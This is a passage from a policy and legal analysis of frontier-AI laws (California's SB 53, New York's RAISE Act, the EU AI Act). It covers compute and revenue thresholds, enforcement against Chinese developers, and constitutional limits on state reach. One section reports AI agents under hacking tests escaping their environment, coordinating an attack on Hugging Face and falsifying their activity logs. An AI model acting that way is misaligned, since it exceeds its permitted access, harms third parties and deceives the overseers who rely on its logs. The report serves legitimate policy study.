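But this does not make all of the company's smaller models frontier models. The framework and the transparency report concern only frontier models, and the act encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller ones. Suppose Anthropic and Moonshot each released a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, and only Anthropic had already trained a frontier model. Neither release would require a transparency report. California would still require Anthropic to have a framework and report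 incidents for its larger model, and to protect whistleblowers among the staff who work on its risks. It would require nothing of Moonshot, although the two new models might be equally dangerous.

### Conglomerates and start-ups

The revenue test sorts Chinese developers very differently from the computation test. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, earns most of its money from online shopping. Its revenue in the year to March 2025 was 996 billion yuan, or about $137 billion, more than 270 times the threshold. The act counts revenue from any source, so Alibaba would exceed the threshold even if it sold no AI. Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, exceed it as easily. A single training run above 10^26 operations would therefore make any of these companies a large frontier developer.

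The revenue threshold is high for a start-up. Moonshot would need about $42 million a month to pass it, equivalent to 2.1 million customers each paying $20 a month. Two of its Chinese rivals disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, earned about 312 million yuan (roughly $43 million) in 2024, and MiniMax earned about $31 million. Both would have stayed below the threshold even if their revenue had grown tenfold in a year. If Moonshot's revenue is on a similar scale and it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have to publish a short page about the model and report critical incidents, but it would not face a fine under the act for failing to do so.

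The affiliate rule could change whether the thresholds catch two of these companies. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controller with it. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. If that stake amounted to control, Alibaba's revenue would count towards Moonshot's total and put the start-up far over the revenue threshold. The act does not define control, but a minority stake usually does not qualify unless it comes with power over management. Later funding rounds may also have diluted Alibaba's stake.

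DeepSeek has a stronger link because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's fees would count as an affiliate's revenue. A fund that manages $10 billion, returns 25% in a year and keeps a fifth of the profit earns $500 million in performance fees alone. DeepSeek could therefore become or stop being a large developer depending on how Chinese shares perform, even if its models don't change.

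### Two wider definitions that did not survive

Legislators in both California and New York considered definitions that could have reached efficient developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early version of SB 1047 also covered any model reasonably expected to have "similar performance capabilities" to a model above 10^26 operations, judged by commonly used benchmarks. The final bill had no such clause.

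The early clause might well have covered Kimi K3, given its coding results. But the clause's reliance on benchmark scores fitted badly with the rest of the bill. The March 2024 version required developers to decide, before training began, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. A developer can count its planned training operations in advance, but it learns a model's benchmark scores only after training. A small company might therefore have learned that the bill covered its model only after breaking a duty that applied before training. Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of tests, and developers can train models to do well on those tests.

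The European act keeps something close to the clause in the Commission's power to designate models. A company's extra duties follow the Commission's decision, so the company does not have to guess when they begin. But a model can be in use across Europe before the Commission acts, and if its weights are public, people outside the company will already have copies.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of those models, a process called distillation, if the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this wider definition with California's and dropped distillation.

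SB 53's wording gives no sign that the computation used to train a large model counts towards the total for a smaller model trained on its outputs. A developer can therefore use the results of an enormous training run while counting only its own computation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training.

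Even so, the original clause would have caught fewer Chinese developers than its wording suggests. The act's duties applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, which is above the $5 million threshold for a distilled model but far below the company-wide one. Prosecutors would also have had to prove that the model being distilled was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan's disclosure means that many Claude models were not. The legislature would also have had to rewrite the spending test to make the clause useful against foreign developers.

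### Why legislators draw a line, and the review due in January

The main argument for thresholds is that they spare small firms. SB 53's findings state the aim of following the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that a threshold that is too broad also subjects relatively harmless models to needless regulation. Counting operations is also practical because a developer can do it early and without asking a regulator.

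These are good reasons to exempt a student project or a small company's specialised model. They are weaker for a laboratory whose model competes with the best in the world but which is efficient or has little revenue. The legislature anticipated this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California may then need further legislation.

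In its yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes needed so that "frontier model" covers models actually at the frontier and "large frontier developer" covers companies with ample resources. The department can only advise the legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computation threshold from 2027. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

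The department's review must weigh criteria that conflict. Besides early notice and outside verification, they include the simplicity of the test and the thresholds used in international standards and federal law. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would match the European figure and keep the test a simple count. It would probably cover the leading Chinese models of 2026, along with more American ones. But better methods would eventually let capable models fall below the new threshold, as they have with the old one, and outsiders would still have trouble checking the count.

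A capability test would follow the frontier more closely than a size threshold, but it would be harder to tell early on which models are covered. One candidate is pretraining loss, the measure discussed in Kaplan's article, which records how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed in November that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on it. Because loss measures what a training run achieved, a laboratory that trained a capable model efficiently would still be covered. However, loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds, and a regulator would need access to the model or have to rely on the developer to report the figure.

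The revenue threshold is easier to fix. A test based on money raised, or on spending on research and computing, would cover well-funded start-ups that sell little and still leave out small firms. Alibaba's shopping revenue would also no longer affect whether Qwen is subject to the stricter duties, though Alibaba would presumably meet the new test through its AI spending anyway.

Newsom has proposed going further. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from the Government Operations Agency that call for state baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow" and for independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that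 Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Standards for all AI companies could cover Moonshot regardless of its revenue or how little computation it used, and without some other exemption they would also cover a five-person start-up in Oakland.

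## Enforcing duties on a developer with no local presence

Standards for all AI companies would cover Moonshot, but California would still have to enforce them against a company in Beijing. To enforce a duty, a state has to detect the breach, bring the developer before a court, win a penalty and collect it. If it can't, it has to keep the product off its market. Lehane's complaint that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies concerns all of these steps, some of which are much harder than others.

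### Noticing a breach

SB 53 relies on the public to notice many violations. A large frontier developer must publish its framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, made the first complaint based on such a comparison in February 2026, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against models deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research once a model reached "high" risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and according to the group released it without the safeguards.

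OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it had no definitive test for this. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project complained again in September, alleging that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on loss of control.

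Both complaints were possible because OpenAI had written down detailed commitments. A developer that publishes nothing breaks the duty to publish, but outsiders have no promises to check it against. The Attorney General would need the developer's training records even to prove that breach.

California can demand evidence from an American company. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September 2026 in an inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. A Californian subpoena has no force in China, and a Chinese company that wanted to cooperate might not be free to, because China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

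Employees are the other likely source of information. SB 53 lets staff who work on catastrophic risks sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger, and the court can award them legal fees. This protects an engineer in San Francisco, but one in Hangzhou who wrote to California's Attorney General would have little reason to count on it.

### From lawsuit to fine

Only California's Attorney General can sue for fines under SB 53. The court must have jurisdiction over the developer, which depends on the developer's dealings with California, and the state must deliver the court papers. Papers for a developer in China have to go through the country's Ministry of Justice, which can take many months, because China does not accept service by post from abroad. If the developer then ignores the case, the court can rule against it by default.

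Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider outside the Union to appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, responds to the AI Office, and must resign and inform the Office if it believes the provider is breaking its obligations. Open-weight models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative gives the regulator a contact within the Union, but the Commission's fines fall on the provider, whose assets may be outside it.

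South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires large foreign providers to name a domestic representative. Those that don't can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The filing rules in New York and Illinois are looser. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, all three required contacts can live abroad.

| Law | Largest fine | Power to remove a model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction |
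| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None in the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file | No withdrawal order, but deploying without a filing is unlawful |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to file | No withdrawal order, but deploying without a filing is unlawful |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

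SB 53's fine depends on how severe the violation was. It applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow their own framework, or that make misleading statements about their risks or compliance. Smaller frontier developers have duties too, but the act sets no fine for breaching them.

SB 53's penalty clause leaves out small developers, but the Attorney General might be able to pursue them under California's Unfair Competition Law. That law treats a breach of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, and it allows injunctions and fines of up to $2,500 for each violation. SB 53 provides that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", according to the copy in AGORA. A small developer would answer that the legislature left it out on purpose.

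A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, but less than a thousandth of one percent for Alibaba. The European maximum, applied to Alibaba's revenue of $137 billion, would be about $4.1 billion. New York and Illinois charge $365,000 a year for failing to file, which a large company could treat as the price of keeping its list of owners private. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed both the higher fines and the prohibition.

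The New York and Illinois acts are not yet in force, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois framework duty, like the audit duty, starts only in 2028. The Commission can already use its powers over general-purpose models, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025. These models include DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The Commission can act sooner on newer models such as Kimi K3, but its cases are slow. Under a different law, it fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening formal proceedings.

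### Collecting the fine

The best evidence on collecting fines concerns Clearview AI, a New York company that ignored European regulators. It gathers photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces the ability to search them. In 2022 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million for using Europeans' faces without a legal basis. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in September 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million.

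Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no office or customers in the European Union, that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law, did not apply to it, and that the decision was "unenforceable". It did not file an objection, so under Dutch law it lost the right to appeal and the fine became final. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, said that Clearview had ignored the fines in the European Union, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The Dutch authority had already said it was looking at whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Managers are easier to reach than a bank account in New York because they have to travel.

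Clearview contested a British fine of £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought British law did not reach the company. A higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the law did apply and sent the case back. Three and a half years after the regulator announced the fine, the parties were still arguing over whether it had the power to impose one.

Clearview did agree to restrict its business after the American Civil Liberties Union sued it in Illinois under the state's biometric data law. In a 2022 settlement, it promised to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. American courts can seize Clearview's assets and punish it for contempt, but they generally refuse to enforce a foreign government's fine.

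California would face the same obstacle in China. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments between private parties, beginning with a Los Angeles judgment that a court in Wuhan recognised in 2017. But a fine owed to an American state is a claim by a foreign government, which a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce. The state could still take any money or property that the company kept in the United States, which would be plenty for a large conglomerate with American subsidiaries but possibly nothing for a start-up in Hangzhou.

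### Taking a product off the market

A regulator that can't collect a fine may still be able to stop sales, but none of the enacted state laws gives officials explicit power to order a model's withdrawal. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

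The filing rules in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) come closest to a licence. A developer needs a current filing to have access to the market, but the state must accept any complete filing, however dangerous the model. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists only fines as penalties for breaking the act. An attorney general could seek an injunction against an unregistered developer under general laws against illegal business practices, but it would work only if the developer obeyed the court.

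Article 93 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, and then to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 20 of China's Interim Measures goes further. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. China can do this without the company's cooperation because it already filters the traffic that crosses its border, which no American state does.

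Two actions against DeepSeek in early 2025 show how much enforcement depends on the company's willingness to cooperate. Both concerned privacy rather than a model's dangerous capabilities. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. The two Chinese companies behind the service answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website kept working.

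DeepSeek was still serving users in Italy in June 2025, when the country's competition authority opened a separate case over the company's weak warnings that its answers could be false. This time DeepSeek negotiated, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly. DeepSeek had denied being subject to European law, but within a year it accepted an Italian regulator's terms, although these were much easier to meet than the first regulator's.

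South Korea's privacy regulator got a better result. It wrote to DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and the company appointed a Korean representative on 10 February. DeepSeek then admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and, on the regulator's recommendation, suspended new downloads on 15 February, though existing users could keep using the app. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent, and DeepSeek stopped the transfers. Downloads resumed on 28 April.

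The two regulators had similar laws, and DeepSeek had no office in either country. Korea's regulator relied on persuasion and offered DeepSeek a way back into the market, which the company evidently wanted enough to accept. A state attorney general could try the same with a Chinese developer, and it might well work for a duty that is easy to meet, such as publishing a transparency report. It is less promising for a duty that would delay a release, because the developer would weigh its Californian sales against the risk of falling behind competitors.

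### Models that anyone can copy

The Korean suspension worked because the app was a service that DeepSeek ran. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights as well, and a regulator has much less control over published weights. Under SB 53, publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition covers making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The developer must therefore publish a transparency report by the day of release. If it doesn't, copies of the model remain available, because Hugging Face and similar sites can host the files, cloud companies can run the model for their customers, and users can keep it on private servers.

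On 29 January 2025, the day before the Garante's order, Microsoft added DeepSeek's R1 to its Azure cloud. Customers who used that copy sent their data to Microsoft and none to China. This solves most of the problem for a privacy regulator, which is concerned with what happens to data on the developer's servers. But dangerous capabilities come with the weights, so a model that can help someone build a biological weapon can do so wherever it is hosted.

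California's act, as described earlier, places no duties on these hosts, and neither does New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host, license or build on other developers' models. So an American cloud company could lawfully rent out an unregistered Chinese model in Albany without filing anything with New York.

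European law partly addresses the problem of open-weight models from foreign developers, because a company that builds one into a product for the European market can itself become the provider. The Commission's power to recall a model covers only the official files, not the copies people have already downloaded. A regulator can stop an open-weight model only before its release, when a foreign laboratory does not need anyone in the regulator's country.

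### The companies in between

Most foreign developers reach American customers through companies with offices in the United States, so a state that cannot fine the developer can put pressure on those companies.

Apple and Google control most app distribution on phones. In June 2025, after DeepSeek declined to withdraw its apps from Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported them to both companies as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The companies had to examine the report but could decide for themselves whether to remove the apps. The US Congress had gone further with TikTok in 2024, passing a law that threatened app stores and hosting companies with fines of $5,000 per user if they kept distributing the app while ByteDance owned it. Apple and Google removed TikTok in January 2025 and restored it a month later, only after the new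 administration promised not to enforce the law. Montana had earlier passed a similar law with a fine of $10,000 a day, but a federal judge blocked it in 2023 before it took effect.

Regulators could reach a foreign developer through cloud companies, which rent computers to developers and run finished models for customers. SB 1047's customer-identification rule would have applied to the renting of computers. A rule for hosting might prohibit an American company from offering a frontier model whose developer had not made the required filings. That rule would be enforceable, but the American company would bear the consequences of a foreign developer's failure to file, and it might simply drop the model.

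Business customers are the third point of pressure, and regulators used it successfully in Clearview's case. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview without a legal basis. The Dutch regulator later warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect large fines if they used the service. Regulators could reach all of these customers. State governments can also choose what they buy, and New York banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in February 2025.

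None of this helps with people who download a model for private use, who are the main concern behind laws about catastrophic misuse. The companies in between give a state leverage over the commercial market, where the handicap objection about lost sales applies, but much less leverage over terrorists.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The largest American laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have all published safety frameworks, and several did so before the act required it. At the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with one. Three were from outside the United States (Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada), and none was Chinese.

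The absence of Chinese names is weak evidence that Chinese developers are defying the law. They may well have trained nothing above 10^26 operations, in which case they have no duties under it. Alibaba could also have passed that threshold and ignored the law, or read it as applying only to developers in the state. Outsiders cannot tell these three cases apart. Compliance is uncertain even among American companies. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

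That hearing concerned an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which AI agents it was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

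The act lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm on the scale that the act calls catastrophic. The hack came nowhere near meeting any of these three. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and falsifying logs seems to fit that description well. The act excuses deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception. The remaining condition is that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Snow did not say in the quoted remark which condition failed, and a different official could plausibly have decided the other way.

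Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. In August, after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though it had opposed both bills (Constantin, 2026). In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of reported incidents. Because the summary must be anonymous, it won't show whether any foreign developer has filed a report.

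California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The grounds he announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) are public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 is not among them. He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the alleged practices.

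A developer that breaks its published framework or misleads the public about it can be fined under SB 53, so a claim under the act may have been available. The older laws offer stronger remedies. Four hundred violations of the Unfair Competition Law, at $2,500 each, equal the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, and courts can count violations by the number of people misled. The older laws also let a judge order a company to change how it works, which SB 53 does not mention.

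OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found. Other states have also pursued OpenAI. In June, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harms from ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges deceptive practices. In August, Alabama issued a subpoena about the hack, which its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California has been investigating xAI since January over sexual images that people made with its Grok model.

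Enforcement has therefore fallen on American developers, as Lehane predicted, but only partly because of their nationality. California is also suing TikTok, which has a Chinese parent, over harm to children, and it can do so effectively because TikTok has offices and revenue in the United States. Alibaba and ByteDance are exposed to enforcement for the same reason. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the companies that Sacks and others cite as evidence that China is catching up, are much less exposed.

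Bonta's suit also rests on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. If the legislature repealed the act, the suit could continue on the grounds he announced, and OpenAI would still be easier to sue than Moonshot. The act adds a little to that difference, because companies that obey it must publish commitments that a prosecutor can later quote. But the difference comes mainly from OpenAI having people and money within a court's reach. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a laboratory in Beijing, Bonta could have drafted much the same complaint, and the laboratory could have treated it as Clearview treated the Dutch fine.

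## Legal limits on a state's reach beyond its borders

A developer that California sues under SB 53 can argue that the state has no authority over it, whether or not it obeyed the act. A developer in Nevada could make some of the same arguments as one in Beijing, because the US Constitution limits what one state can do to businesses in another.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations. Courts infer from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this inferred limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Challengers have used it to attack state laws in three ways:

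- They can show that a law discriminates against outsiders. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that stopped dealers from selling milk they had bought cheaply from farmers in Vermont, because the rule protected New York's own farmers.
- They can show that a law's burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Courts call this the Pike test, after a 1970 case in which Arizona ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state. The grower already packed them in California and would have had to build a packing plant in Arizona for about $200,000.
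- They can argue that a law controls business conducted wholly in other states. Judges disagree about whether this is a separate test at all.

### National Pork Producers v. Ross

In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small for them to lie down, stretch their limbs or turn around, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost of larger pens falls on farmers elsewhere. The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued. They conceded that the rule treats Californian and outside farmers alike, so they could not argue that it discriminated against farmers from other states. A district court dismissed their case, an appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four in *National Pork Producers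 Council v. Ross* (2023).

The producers argued that earlier cases had created an "almost per se" ban on state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, replied that in each of those cases a state was protecting its own businesses, as New York had with milk. He added that nearly all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders. The four dissenters agreed with him on this point.

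The justices disagreed about whether judges applying the Pike test can weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral and health interests at all. Justice Antonin Scalia had complained in 1988 that such balancing was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The justices also disagreed about whether the producers had alleged a burden substantial enough to weigh.

| Justices | Can judges do the weighing? | Substantial burden alleged? | Vote |
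|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send back to the lower court |

In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), six justices thought judges could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. Only four thought both, so the producers lost. This balancing test, known as the Pike test, survived, and a challenger with stronger evidence of a burden could still win. But given the views the justices expressed, a company challenging an AI law would probably have to persuade Sotomayor or Kagan, because Barrett would find it no easier to weigh preventing mass casualties against economic costs than preventing cruelty to pigs.

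### SB 53 and RAISE under the three tests

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act discriminates against out-of-state companies. SB 53 burdens companies based in California most, which is the opposite of what the milk rule did.

The industry's case therefore depends on the other two tests. Perault and Ramaswamy made this case for a16z in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025). They pointed out that a pork producer could raise all its pigs to California's standard, set aside some of its farms for Californian pork, or stop selling there, and could pass at least part of the cost on to customers. They argued that AI developers lack these choices because a developer of an open-weight model cannot keep it out of a state, a safety protocol cannot cover only one state's users, and a free chatbot has no price to raise. They also doubted the benefits of state AI laws, since a malicious developer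 could complete all the paperwork and still offer a harmful product.

The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that changes in the internet weaken claims that state laws burden national commerce. In the 1997 Pataki case, a federal judge struck down a New York law on online material harmful to minors because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Websites can now locate their users. In 2025 the Supreme Court took account of how the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic sites to check ages, though that was a free-speech case.

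The reply works for services that a developer runs itself. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse users in China, so they could refuse users in New York. But a16z is right that it doesn't work for published weights. Its main worry, though, was start-ups, and these laws impose few requirements on developers with under $500 million in revenue. It was also writing about the 2025 version of RAISE, before New York dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Several large laboratories had published safety frameworks before any state required one, so it is hard to call the duty to publish one an excessive burden.

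The shortage of evidence also favours the states. *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026) argues that judges almost never have the data to compare the costs and benefits of a state AI law well. The challenger has to show that the law's burden is clearly excessive, so a law whose burden can't be measured usually stands. The First Amendment may provide a stronger objection, since courts have struck down some laws that force companies to publish statements, but that objection would be the same wherever the developer was.

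SB 53's main legal weakness is that it doesn't mention location. The pork case concerned a rule on sales inside California. Gorsuch distinguished that rule from an Illinois takeover law that the Court struck down in 1982 and that directly regulated transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Lower courts have kept enforcing that distinction. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, struck down part of a Californian law that gave artists 5% of the price when their work was resold. The state could not apply the law to a sale in New York merely because the seller lived in California. In 2025, two years after the pork case, the Eighth Circuit blocked Minnesota from regulating the prices at which drug manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state. American Innovators Network (2025), a group that campaigns against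 state AI laws, cites that ruling in a legal memo.

If California fined a Nevada laboratory with no Californian users for failing to publish a framework, the laboratory could make a good case by comparing itself to the art seller in New York. It could also argue that, unlike the pork producers, it could not escape the rule by leaving the California market, because it had never entered it. A court would probably avoid the problem by reading SB 53 more narrowly, since judges prefer interpretations that keep a statute constitutional. That preference is one of the better arguments for Wiener's view that the duties arise from offering a model to Californians.

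RAISE avoids most of this difficulty, because a developer that keeps its models out of New York has no duties there. Perault and Ramaswamy object that the clause covers models "deployed" in New York, so a developer in Seattle could become liable because another company used its model in a New York product. Their objection has merit, and the pork case does not settle it. Proposition 12 binds the businesses that sell pork in California, so an Iowa farmer who doesn't meet its standards breaks no law, but RAISE puts the duty directly on the Seattle developer. A court could reasonably limit the clause to developers that offer the model to New Yorkers or knowingly supply someone who does. The clause's explicit reference to New York gives a judge text to interpret, and SB 53 has no comparable reference.

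### California's presumption about its own statutes

A foreign developer can also invoke the presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders, as a16z did against SB 1047. California's courts presume that the legislature did not intend a statute to govern events outside the state unless the statute's words, purpose, subject or history clearly show that it did. They apply the presumption to each event separately, so the law can cover some of a company's conduct without covering all of it.

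*Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011) is the leading modern example. Three instructors from Colorado and Arizona trained customers of Oracle, a software company, and sometimes travelled to California to work. California's Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the days they worked in California. It also held that the Unfair Competition Law, the statute behind Bonta's suit against OpenAI, did not cover their unpaid overtime in other states, even though Oracle had its headquarters in California at the time.

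Under this approach, only some of SB 53 might apply to a firm in Hangzhou with an app in California. The firm owes a transparency report when it releases a model, and releasing it to Californians is an event in California, like the instructors' working days there. The whistleblower rules concern how the firm treats staff in Hangzhou, so the presumption against applying them would be strong. It is less clear whether the framework requirement would apply, because the framework describes work done in China but exists to protect the public from a product used in California. Courts might therefore enforce the act's release duties against a foreign developer but not its workplace duties, which would leave it with fewer duties than a competitor in San Francisco.

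### Minimum contacts

Even if the statute applies, a court needs power over the defendant. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has required a company to have "minimum contacts" with a state before that state's courts can hear a case against it. The company must have deliberately done something connected with the state, and the lawsuit must relate to that conduct.

*J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011) concerned a worker in New Jersey who injured his hand in a metal-cutting machine made by a British company. The company sold its machines through an American distributor, and no more than four reached New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that New Jersey's courts could not hear the case, because the company had sought customers in the United States generally and had not targeted New Jersey.

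Online services have a weaker defence. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), a Californian sued the Canadian payments company for collecting his data while he was buying clothes on his phone. Shopify argued that it served the whole country and had not singled out California. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the company had knowingly collected data from a device in California. A Chinese developer that runs accounts for Californians, takes their payments and stores their conversations closely resembles Shopify. A developer that only publishes weights on Hugging Face is more like the British manufacturer, since it may not know whether anyone in California has downloaded them. California's claim to jurisdiction is therefore weakest over developers that release open models and do no business in the state.

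Federal law could reach further than state law. A federal court can sometimes count a foreign company's contacts with the whole country, so small numbers of users in each state add up. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional limits on federal jurisdiction are looser than those on the states. Lehane's complaint about enforcement is therefore partly an argument for a federal law, provided that the law covers Chinese companies.

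### Federal override

Congress can settle the Commerce Clause question by overriding state AI laws or by clearly authorising state laws that the courts would otherwise strike down. It has done neither. According to Farlow's *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on most state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have lasted ten years in its first version and five in its last.

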